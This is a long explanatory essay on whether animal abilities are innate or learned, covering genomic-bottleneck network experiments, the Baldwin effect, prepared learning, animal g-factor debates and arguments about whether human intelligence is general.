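Zador and three colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that is competent before it has any experience, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used two artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. The larger one does the task and stands for the brain. The smaller one stands for the genome and only produces the larger network's *weights*, which are the strengths of its connections.

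Each unit in the large network has a label, a string of 0s and 1s that works like a set of chemical markers. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the pair as follows:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
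3. Replace the large network's weights with those predictions.
4. Train the large network briefly again, and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

The small network has too few adjustable numbers to store every weight of the large network, so it has to capture regularities among them. For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The table shows the share of new images that the large network classified correctly with weights straight from the small network, and after ordinary training without compression. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

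| Task | Compression | Before any training | Ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked for video games. A network that played *BeamRider* still performed almost perfectly from its first game after about 3,500-fold compression.

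Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compressing a network this way would keep what was generally useful and discard the rest, but the results were mixed. A network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But a network compressed on photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images, compared with about 20 from a random start. It learned as fast as a network given all the original weights, although the small network passed on only 1/92 as many numbers.

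The benefit depended on which layers the researchers transferred. The first two, which are closest to the image, helped more when they came through the small network than when they were copied directly. The last two, which are closest to the final decision, made learning slower than a random start did.

In another experiment, which resembles the lion's move to the Sahara, a simulated cheetah had to run forward as fast as it could. Without compression, it often found odd solutions such as sliding on its back, while the compressed version ran normally from its first attempt. Shuvaev and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed cheetah did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts, much faster than an uncompressed one whose strange tricks no longer worked. Although its inherited skill failed at first, it was still a good starting point for learning.

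However, the compression here was only 4.9-fold, and even the *BeamRider* result is far below the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain seems to need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method scales well because labels grow slowly as a network gets larger. A network with as many neurons as a human brain would need labels of only 37 digits. But short labels are enough only if the wiring is very regular, and we don't know how regular the wiring of a human brain is.

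The training also differs importantly from evolution, because what the large network learns goes straight back into its "genome", whereas an animal's children don't inherit what it learned. On their original task, the compressed networks started out better than the others but improved at the same rate, so the method explains how an animal could be born competent more than how it could be born a quick learner.

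### When is learning worth the trouble?

Being born competent has an obvious advantage, because mistakes can kill. Shuvaev and colleagues describe it with a simple formula:

p(t+1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))].

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it does the right thing, and α is how dangerous it is to do the wrong thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is in days and α is 0.1. An animal that does the right thing 98% of the time from birth has about a 94% chance of surviving its first 30 days. That chance falls to about 58% if the animal does the right thing only half the time for its first ten days and 98% of the time after that.

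The formula leaves out parents, who can keep a clumsy youngster alive, and changes in which behavior works best. Without these factors, it implies that no animal should learn anything.

In a 1991 analysis of environmental change, the biologist David Stephens distinguished whether the environment is predictable within an individual's lifetime from whether it is predictable from one generation to the next. According to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), he concluded that learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within a single generation.

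An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Two animals each live for 100 days, and each day there is food at either site A or site B. One animal has an instinct to go to A. The other is a learner that chooses at random for ten days, then settles on a site where it has found food.

| Where the food is | Days fed, instinct | Days fed, learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A, in every generation | 100 | 95 |
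| At one site for a whole lifetime, but A or B at random in each generation | 50 on average | 95 |
| At A or B at random each day | 50 | 50 |

Learning does better than instinct only in the middle row. If nothing changes, the learner wastes five days rediscovering what it could have inherited. If everything changes daily, its experience is useless, and it still has to feed the brain tissue that stores it. In the middle row, the instinctive animal's average of 50 understates its disadvantage, because it starves in every generation that has its food at B.

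Zador gives the similar example of a fruit-eating animal that could inherit a tendency to look for trees but must learn where its local groves are. The lions also fit this pattern, because the way to seize a large animal changes little over thousands of generations, while the local prey can differ between prides' ranges yet stay the same for a lion's lifetime. Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact, though. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that comparing species requires assumptions about their evolutionary past that are often impossible to check.

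Fruit flies breed quickly enough for researchers to control the conditions under which they evolve. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) bred populations of flies for 30 generations, separately varying how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the right place to lay eggs and how often the right place stayed the same. Some combinations favoured learning and others selected against it, as Stephens's distinction predicts. A simple rule such as "change favours learning" would not predict this result.

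Lifespan also affects whether learning evolves. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals needed about 20 time steps to learn where to forage, which is 4% of a 500-step life but 40% of a 50-step life. Learning evolved less often in the short-lived animals, especially where the environment changed rarely or only slightly, because genetic change could then partly keep up without learning.

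### Can learned behaviour become instinctive?

If a behaviour stays useful for many generations, selection should favour animals that need less and less experience to acquire it. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a version of this idea in 1896, and biologists now call it the *Baldwin effect*. Animals that can learn the behaviour survive, and among their descendants selection favours those whose genes already provide part of it. The effect doesn't require parents to pass on what they have learned.

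Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their 1,000 simulated organisms had 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a tiny brain. A gene could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it open for the organism to set during its life. At the start, a quarter of the genes fixed their connections as present, a quarter fixed them as absent, and half left them open.

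Only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings was useful. A brain with 19 connections right was no better than a brain with none right, so nothing guided evolution towards the answer. If every gene were fixed, about one in a thousand random populations of 1,000 would contain the right setting. Even then, the organism would not pass on its advantage, because mating would mix its genes with those of a partner that most likely had many wrong connections.

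Learning changed this. An organism had 1,000 trials, and in each it set all its open connections at random. If it hit on the right setting, it recognised this and stopped. Its fitness, which determined how likely it was to become a parent, was

1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials it had left. An organism that never succeeded scored 1, and one born with the right setting scored 20.

An organism can succeed only if none of its genes is fixed the wrong way. The chance of this at the start is 0.75^20, or about 3 in 1,000. Roughly a sixth of those organisms have few enough open connections to find the answer in 1,000 guesses. So a successful learner should turn up in about one starting population in two, instead of one in a thousand, and it can have far more offspring than its neighbours.

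From then on, each correctly fixed gene brings a reward, because it halves the number of settings to search:

| Open connections (the rest correct) | Average trials needed | Fitness if it takes that long |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Learning turned a single spike of fitness into a slope that evolution could climb. In the published run, genes fixed the wrong way almost disappeared within 50 generations and correct ones spread, but many connections stayed open. Part of the reason is that an organism with two open connections does almost as well as one with none, as the table shows. That left little difference in fitness for selection to act on, and chance could preserve the open genes.

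The simulation showed that the Baldwin effect is possible, under conditions that strongly favored it. The right answer never changed, and an organism knew at once when it had found it. Every wasted learning trial also reduced the organism's number of offspring.

In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) found the opposite tendency in genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs by selecting, recombining and mutating them. Each program only had to turn each input into a single number, and a separate learner then worked out how to get from that number to the right answer. The learner started from scratch for every program in every generation, so what it learned was never inherited.

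In one problem, programs received eight inputs, each +1 or −1, and had to determine whether the number of −1s among four of them was even. Programs without a learner solved it completely in 2 of 30 runs. Programs with a *random forest*, a learner that combines many simple decision trees, did so in all 30. From the first generation to the last, the best program's accuracy with the learner rose from 71% to 100%, while its accuracy on its own fell from 71% to 39%.

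A program that adds up the four inputs gives the learner what it needs, because the total determines how many inputs are −1. The total isn't itself a good guess at whether that number is even or odd, but with a learner available to work that out, nothing rewards the program for guessing.

Le compared 63 combinations of problem and learner, including some with no learner. Learning's contribution grew over the generations in 44 of them. The program came to solve the problem unaided in only four, and three of those had no learner that could have helped.

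He explains the difference with Giles Mayley's 1996 analysis. Learning helps evolution find good genes, but it also hides bad ones, because an animal that learns to compensate for an inherited weakness survives and passes it on. Behaviour should become instinctive only when the drawbacks of learning outweigh the benefit of this protection. Le's learner lost no fitness by learning, whereas every trial reduced the fitness of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms.

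Computer programs solving number puzzles are weak evidence about animals, but both effects also appear in fruit flies. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, studied flies choosing where to lay their eggs. The opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of an inherited preference in some circumstances and slowed it in others.

If the division depends on how much harm an animal suffers while it is still learning, then species that care for their young should rely more on learning. A one-year-old lion that hunts badly still eats, because adults kill prey for it. A hatchling turtle gets no help, so it has to inherit the ability to find the sea. This would also fit the long childhood of humans, though large brains and long childhoods may go together for other reasons.

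### Instincts about what to learn

Instinct and learning can also work together, because an animal inherits tendencies to learn some things more easily than others. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*.

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that flashed and clicked at each lick. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. When the flavour and the flash-and-click were tested separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank the "bright, noisy" water. The shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had met the same signals, but each learned to avoid the kind that would usually be linked to its illness or pain in nature. The review *Origins of Knowledge* treats this as a standard case of an inherited bias in learning.

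The bias helps a rat learn which food made it ill. Illness may follow a bad meal by hours, during which the rat has seen and heard thousands of things but eaten only a few. If it treated all of them as equally likely causes, it would need to be poisoned many times to identify the right one. Rats can learn to avoid a new flavour after one illness, and Adams and Dickinson relied on this ability to make rats avoid their food pellets. Other species have different biases. In a 1971 experiment, bobwhite quail, which find food mainly by sight, readily learned to avoid blue water after it was followed by illness, while rats did not.

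Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, showed that selection can create such a bias in flies. For dozens of generations they paired a bitter chemical with either a colour or a smell, and varied how reliable each pairing was. Flies whose ancestors had a reliable smell and an unreliable colour became better at learning from the smell and worse at learning from the colour. So a species' history can change what its members find easy to learn, even when they don't inherit the answer. Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition* reports that the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, so nobody can examine those flies again.

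Songbirds have to learn their songs, but they inherit a bias about whom to imitate. In the 1970s the ethologists Peter Marler and Susan Peters raised young swamp sparrows on artificial songs, some made from swamp sparrow syllables and some from those of the related song sparrow. The birds copied the swamp sparrow syllables, even when the researchers had arranged them in a song sparrow rhythm, and ignored the song sparrow syllables.

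Zebra finches show even better how inherited tendencies can act through learning. A male raised without hearing any song develops an abnormal one. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues used such birds as tutors for young males, then used the pupils as tutors for the next group. The pupils imitated their tutors with small changes, and within three or four generations the birds sang much like wild finches, though none had ever heard a wild song. Calling their song either instinctive or learned would be misleading, since each bird learned it from another but shared biases determined the direction of the changes.

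Inherited tendencies can also disrupt what an animal has learned. Keller and Marian Breland had studied with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour largely by its rewards. They then trained animals for shows and advertisements, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, published that year, they described how instinct repeatedly interfered with the behaviour they had trained.

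A raccoon learned to drop a coin into a metal box for food, though it was reluctant to let go. Given two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them in and out of the box, the way raccoons handle food in water. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. At first they did so eagerly, but over weeks they began to drop the coins, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Some became so slow that they did not earn enough food in a day.

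The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. Reward alone doesn't easily explain it, because the rubbing and rooting delayed the food and so should have faded. The most likely explanation is that the coins became signals of food, and the animals began to treat them as food. Lind's simulated ravens also came to value an object because food followed it, but his model doesn't include a pig's inherited tendency to root at such an object.

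The drift also got worse with practice, which suggests that more time may not be enough for a displaced animal to adapt. Time helps when the new place rewards something the species is prepared to learn. A lion that meets its first seal has to learn that a strange shape on the sand is worth stalking, which is probably well within its abilities. A raccoon that must give up its coins to eat has something harder to learn, even though the task is simpler and it gets food every time it succeeds.

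## Do animals have general intelligence?

A raccoon that can't stop rubbing its coins may still learn other things quickly. Whether we should call it generally intelligent depends on which of two meanings we have in mind, since researchers use the phrase for both. One concerns differences between individuals, such as whether a mouse that is good at mazes also tends to be good at telling smells apart. The other concerns a whole species, such as whether raccoons can cope with problems their ancestors never met. The first doesn't imply the second, because mice could differ consistently from one another and still all be helpless outside their usual habitat.

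### Mice that do well at everything

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in the early twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. They summarise it with a single number for each person, *g*, the part of the scores that different tests share. In the simplest model,

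score on a test = λ × g + whatever is specific to that test,

where λ, the test's *loading*, is how strongly it depends on g. If g is the only thing the tests share, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In humans, g usually accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores.

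*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for g in other animals. The evidence is best for mice. In the standard set of tests, mice learn to associate a signal with danger, act in time to avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, choose between smells, and find their way in a pool of water. Mice that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and g generally accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation in performance.

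A mouse's g also predicts its performance on tasks outside the original tests. Mice with high g are better at ignoring distractions and at holding several things in memory at once, as people with high g are. They are also better at working out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the familiar ones. In one experiment, training the mice's working memory raised their g, mostly by improving their attention.

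The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and found two separate factors instead of a single factor for general intelligence, called g. Another team gave 13 tasks, mostly the same ones, to 99 chimpanzees and found a g. About half of the variation in it was heritable. The first team's result is weaker evidence against g in chimpanzees than it looks, because the team didn't find a single g in two-year-old children either.

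Burkart and colleagues also compared whole species, using a capital *G* for a factor that separates one species from another. A 2006 analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. A single ranking, with great apes at the top, correctly predicted 85% of the differences in order between the groups. A later analysis of 62 primate species used reports of tool use, deception, innovation and similar behaviour instead of laboratory tests. In that analysis, *G* accounted for 65% of the variation and rose with brain size.

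### How strong is the link between tasks?

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) were more skeptical. They collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence. They also warned that the usual methods for extracting a single factor can produce spurious results if researchers misapply them.

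A correlation of 0.185 means that an animal's score on one task accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal in the top half on one task has about a 56% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

This looks hard to reconcile with a g that accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose that a set of k tests all correlate with one another at r. The largest single component, which many animal studies report as g, then accounts for

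[1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

of the total variation. The share depends heavily on how many tests there are:

| Number of tests | No correlation | Correlation of 0.185 | Correlation of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 40% |

Six tests with Poirier's average correlation would produce a "g" that explains 32% of the variance, close to what researchers report for mice. Even three unrelated tests would produce one that explains 33%, and chance correlations in a small sample push the figure higher. The percentage is therefore poor evidence for general intelligence unless we know how many tests it came from.

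Supporters of g have reanalysed and extended Poirier's data. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new analysis covered four mammals, seven birds and a fish, and found a general factor that accounted for 30% of the variation. By the formula above, seven tests with an average correlation of 0.185 would give about the same figure. So the two sides may disagree less about the data than about whether correlations this weak count as general intelligence.

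The low average could also understate the real link, because animal tests are noisy. A pigeon may be sleepy on Tuesday, or guess right by luck. Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If half the variation on each test is noise, both reliabilities are 0.5 and the observed correlation is half the true one. An observed 0.185 would then mean a true correlation of 0.37.

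There is some evidence that single tests are this unreliable. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) gave up to 187 pheasants four versions of nearly the same task, in which a bird had to learn which of two colours led to food. Scores on the four versions were mostly weakly related. If a pheasant's score on one colour task barely predicts its score on another, a weak link between scores on a colour task and a maze doesn't tell us much about whether colour learning and maze learning depend on the same ability.

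### Could boldness or motivation produce g?

A bold, hungry mouse might do better on every test than a nervous mouse that has just eaten, without being any cleverer. Studies of marmosets and their relatives show that motivation and attention can affect results in this way. Females have often solved problems better than males, but they are also keener on food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers counted only the trials in which a male was paying attention, males did as well as females.

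Burkart and colleagues have a good reply for mice. In a 2006 study, researchers tested 43 mice on six learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. General activity, physical fitness and direct measures of fear did not explain g. Mice with a high g did explore more, so boldness remained a possible cause. But in later experiments, giving mice an anxiety-reducing drug or letting young mice explore a dozen new places made them explore more without improving their scores.

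Nobody has run comparable checks on primates. For dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a factor common to different tasks but calls it only a statistical construct until further tests validate it.

The tasks may also be too alike. Scores on five mazes will correlate if some mice have a better sense of direction. The honeybee study has a similar problem. Its bees had to learn which colour or smell led to sugar, then learn the reverse, and then learn that two signals that each meant sugar alone meant none when they appeared together. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues extracted a general factor, but the simplest task's loading on it was 0.94 in one group and almost exactly 1 in the other, so the factor is almost the same as how well the bees learned a simple association. The groups had only about 29 and 21 bees, and the researchers who collected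 the data had thought their samples too small for such an analysis.

*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) mentions one possible explanation, which is that associative learning may link an animal's scores on different tests, whereas humans may be more likely to work out a rule. If so, g would be real in both animals and humans, but it would be a different ability in each.

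A deeper objection is that even strong correlations would not show that a single ability underlies performance on different tasks. Well-maintained cars tend to have both good brakes and good headlights, although separate parts do the braking and the lighting. Similarly, a parasite or a harmful mutation could make a mouse worse at every task even if its brain uses separate machinery for each. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, therefore call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, object to the same inference.

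Burkart and colleagues accept that g needs independent support, and they think its links with attention, working memory and reasoning provide it in mice. This is much stronger evidence than positive correlations alone, and a parasite would not easily explain why training a mouse's memory helps it with other tasks. They suggest an even better test that nobody had yet tried on rodents or primates. Researchers could teach animals a solution in one kind of task, then see whether those with a high g are better at applying it in another.

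Even good evidence for g in a species would not tell us how many kinds of problem an animal can handle. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that g describes a population rather than an individual. A species whose members can do only two things, but whose healthier members do both better, would have a strong g and almost no generality. A population of identical, highly adaptable clones would have no g, because g describes only differences between individuals.

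### Does a large brain help in a new country?

Biologists can find out whether a species copes with new problems by looking at what happens when people release it somewhere new. People have introduced birds to new places for centuries, and have often recorded the failures as well as the successes.

In 2005 the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed 645 introductions of 195 bird species. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The analysis allowed for the effort people had put into each introduction, since releasing more birds improves the chance of success, and for kinship between species, since closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. Biologists later reported a similar pattern in introduced mammals, and then in introduced reptiles and amphibians, though not in Australasia.

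These results support the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, which holds that a large brain helps an animal survive change by letting it find new ways to behave. For example, a bird that has lost its usual food might learn to open a different kind of seed, where a less flexible bird would starve. The hypothesis also predicts that large-brained animals live longer. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* supports this prediction with mortality figures from more than 300 wild populations of 220 species.

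Sol and colleagues also looked at how often each species does something new. Ornithologists publish notes about odd feeding behaviour, and large-brained birds appear in them more often. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, trace this link mainly to new techniques rather than new foods. The Namib lionesses that began to eat seals changed their food more than their technique, so theirs is not the kind of innovation most closely linked to a large brain.

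Brain size could also be a proxy for another trait, such as diet breadth. An animal that eats almost anything is likely to find food in a new country without having to invent anything. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of introductions succeed for species with broad diets and 20% for species with narrow diets, whatever their brain size. If 80% of large-brained species and 30% of small-brained species have broad diets, then large-brained species will succeed 44% of the time and small-brained ones 29%, a gap of 15 points that is due entirely to diet and not to intelligence.

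Researchers can remove this effect by comparing species with similar diets, but doing so may also remove part of the benefit of a large brain. If a species has a broad diet because its members are good at learning to eat new things, then a broad diet is one of the ways a large brain helps.

Life history causes a similar difficulty. Animals with large brains usually grow up slowly and live a long time. A long-lived bird that fails to breed in its first year abroad is more likely to get another chance than a short-lived one. Causation could even run the other way. Burkart and colleagues think that large brains can evolve only in species that already survive well, since an animal likely to die young would benefit little from a brain that takes years to become useful. Defenders of the cognitive buffer hypothesis reply that octopuses are flexible problem-solvers even though most live only a year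 or two.

Birds that live in variable environments tend to have large brains. Those environments may have favoured intelligence, or the large brains may have come first. According to Birding Wire, the biologists Carlos Botero and Trevor Fristoe found that species that already had large brains were more likely to move into such environments. This supports the idea that a large brain is useful in a new place, but does not explain why large brains evolved.

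The introduced birds support the lion argument, but only indirectly. They show that many species can live far outside their ancestral environment, and that the species that succeed are not a random sample. However, a species can establish itself even if most of the released animals die, and selection can change the survivors' descendants. The new country may also pose mostly the same problems as the old one, since a sparrow released in a foreign town still needs seeds and somewhere to nest.

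### Do species differ in intelligence at all?

In 1982, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent, so that a goldfish and a chimpanzee differ in their senses, bodies and motives but not in intellect. When one species did better than another in an experiment, he pointed to *contextual variables*. The goldfish, for example, might not have seen the signal properly or might not have wanted the food much.

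Macphail's hypothesis is useful because researchers who take it seriously have to rule out dull explanations before they accept an exciting one. It is also very hard to refute, because a sceptic can always suggest another contextual variable. Some tests, such as *reversal learning*, are less open to this reply. An animal first learns that food is under the red cup rather than the blue one. Once it chooses correctly almost every time, the experimenter moves the food to the blue cup and measures how long the animal takes to switch. Before the switch, the animal has shown that it can tell the colours apart and wants the food. Burkart and colleagues point out that, of the nine kinds of test in the 2006 primate comparison, reversal learning had the strongest link with G. That is difficult to explain if all the primates are equally intelligent, though some species may give up sooner when a familiar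 cup turns out to be empty.

Many biologists think instead that each species has its own evolved specialisations, and that ranking species on one scale therefore makes no sense. A bird that stores thousands of seeds may have an outstanding memory for places but be ordinary at everything else. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) cites an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed on particular kinds of task, and neither species was better at every kind. Its own analysis of 17 tasks in seven primate species also found no general factor.

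These results conflict less with G than they appear to. Burkart and colleagues note that the seven species were mostly apes and monkeys that earlier work had placed close together. A specialisation can easily hide the small difference in general ability between such similar species, whereas the difference between a lemur and a gorilla is large enough to show. This is plausible, but nobody predicted it in advance. Comparing very different species on the same tests would be a fairer trial of both views.

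Other writers think it is a mistake to treat generality and intelligence as a single quantity. On their view, a professor is more intelligent than a child but not more general, and the same may be true of a human and a mouse. A mouse is a general learner, although it can't learn very much. It perceives its surroundings, predicts what will happen next, acts in real time and learns from its errors, and it does this for food, predators, mates and routes alike.

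Generality can be distinguished precisely from level of ability. Suppose problems come in four kinds, each graded from 1 to 10 in difficulty. One animal solves all four kinds up to grade 3. Another solves foraging problems up to grade 10, two other kinds up to grade 1, and the fourth not at all. Both average 3, but the first is much more general. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up performance over all environments, so it would not separate generality from level in this way.

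This is a useful correction to anyone who calls lions unintelligent because they can't do what humans do, but it is less clear whether animals are general in this sense. Garcia and Koelling's rats learned to associate illness with a flavour but not with flashes and clicks. If rats were simply weak general learners, they should have found these equally simple lessons about equally hard. Their ability is instead uneven in ways that reflect what mattered to their ancestors. A rat seems able to learn about most parts of its life, but much more easily about some than about others.

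### How instinct can support flexible behaviour

All three views are compatible with the assumption behind the lion argument, that the more an animal owes to instinct, the less intelligent it is. The philosopher Marta Halina argues against this assumption. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, she describes what she calls the "Standard View", which divides animals into two groups. On this view, intelligent animals adapt to new situations through imagination, foresight and causal reasoning, while the rest rely on innate programmes and associative learning and fail when conditions change.

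One of her examples of a convincing trick involves the Brelands, who trained the raccoon and the pigs. In the 1970s their company supplied amusement arcades with chickens that appeared to play noughts and crosses and almost never lost. An electronic circuit chose each move, and the chicken, which could not play the game itself, pecked a switch whenever a light flashed.

Halina objects that the Standard View treats most animals as if they were this chicken. She argues that innate priors and associative learning support flexible behaviour rather than hinder it. The rats' bias towards blaming food is an innate prior that speeds up their learning, and Lind's simulated ravens came to look patient through associative learning alone.

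There is also a general reason to expect this. An animal with no biases couldn't decide in time, because it would have too many things to attend to and too many possible actions to try. Burkart and colleagues list several ways evolution can narrow the options without fixing which one the animal chooses. For example, young aye-ayes, marmosets and orangutans are very wary of things they haven't seen their mother or another familiar animal handle. This wariness is a bias the young bring to learning, but what they come to accept depends on what the adults around them handle.

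They also warn that a learned skill can look like instinct. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool without apparent effort, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. The skill has become automatic through practice, as reading does for humans. So we can't infer from the speed and smoothness of a lion's stalk that it is unlearned. A better test is whether the skill varies between populations, or whether an animal raised by foster parents behaves like them.

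Halina concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term, useful for naming a broad area of research but too vague for detailed work. She would rather ask what a particular animal can learn, by what mechanism and under which conditions. Her view would weaken the lion argument's conclusion as well as its premises, because "lions are not generally intelligent" would be too vague to test. But we could still ask how far an animal's skills carry over to new situations, and Halina treats such transfer as a sign of intelligence.

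If inherited parts can support flexible behaviour, animals may not have needed to evolve a separate faculty of general intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested how a brain could become general without one, by comparing brains with the chemistry of single-celled organisms. A bacterium makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. This is wasteful, but when its food changes, the bacterium may already have enzymes that work in a new combination. The extra enzymes also make more combinations possible, so useful changes can evolve more easily.

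Hanson thinks that a general brain may consist of very many specialised tools, with simple ways of searching for combinations that work. Each tool could be as inherited and specialised as any instinct, and the animal would still have general intelligence because it could combine the tools in many ways. This would help explain why people can often recover abilities after brain damage, since the remaining tools may offer another way to do the same thing. It also fits evidence cited by Burkart and colleagues that brains acquire new functions mostly by reusing existing tissue rather than by adding a separate part for each.

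Hanson's suggestion is still an analogy, which he offers as one possibility. Nobody has counted a brain's tools, and the theory could fit almost any ability if we could posit a new tool whenever we needed one. It does imply that animals should be far more adaptable in some respects than in others. Hanson contrasts the brain with the skeleton, which has no spare bones to put to a new use. On this account, a lion on soft sand might put together a new way of hunting within a few months, but its descendants would need many generations of selection to evolve feet better suited to sand.

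## Is human intelligence general?

The lion argument compares lions with humans and assumes that humans have general intelligence. The usual reason for this assumption is that people do well at things none of their ancestors did. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares humans with two specialists. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither could live in the other's environment, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in metal craft they designed themselves. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone for this, since our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

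The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one whale against a whole civilisation. No single person got from spears to submarines. Physics and spaceflight took centuries and a great many people, most of whom began by learning what others had already worked out. Each human brain may have an ability that other animals lack, or humans may have much the same ability as other apes but far better material to use it on. If the second explanation is right, a lion's main handicap could be that it has no written knowledge from other lions to learn from.

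### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defends a strong version of the first explanation. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), he argues that a mind either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that humans have it.

His model is a property of computers. A system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A system that falls just short of this can't make up the difference by being faster. Ruthenis thinks that general intelligence has a threshold of the same kind, and he argues for it roughly as follows:

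1. The world is too big for any mind to represent in full, so a mind has to summarise. It thinks about a ball rather than the particles in it, or about a market rather than each trader.
2. Summaries follow their own rules. Knowing how particles behave doesn't tell anyone how a ball bounces, and grammar doesn't explain what makes a good story.
3. A mind can't know in advance what the next kind of summary will look like. To cope with whatever comes, it must be able to build a model of anything at all and then plan with that model.

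Planning with the new model is the part Ruthenis thinks animals can't do. Suppose you forget everything about noughts and crosses. Someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. He thinks you would see from the rules, almost at once, that the centre square is a good place to start, rather than spend the hour playing random games in your head and noting which moves won. An animal that meets a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it, and it learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it from the same experience.

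He allows that the ability can be weak when it first appears. Working memory may be limited, and instincts may override the ability. Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities, which he explains as a delay between having the ability and making full use of it.

The third step is too strong. Ruthenis says that a mind without this power can't function in a world larger than itself, but lions and wasps function well without it. The argument gives a reason to think that a mind needs the power to understand everything, which most animals have never needed to do.

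### Do humans just have better material?

A critic who replied to Ruthenis online pointed out that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Even a computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing complete. If the bar for general intelligence is similarly low, many animals may have passed it long ago, and everything interesting about humans developed afterwards.

The critic separated three things that might have changed in human evolution: the basic architecture of the brain, the learning methods that run on it, and the content those methods have produced. Other animals remember what happened to them, pursue goals and try different strategies, so the critic saw no sign that humans have a new architecture or a new method. Humans do have language, which lets them add to each other's discoveries instead of starting again in every generation. As a result, the content has grown enormously,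 but gradually, without any single leap in ability.

Ruthenis had expected that in a world without such a threshold, we might watch an octopus do something that plainly benefited it and never be able to work out why. But people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour eventually. The critic answered that most of nature was incomprehensible to humans too, until they had spent a long time accumulating ideas and instruments.

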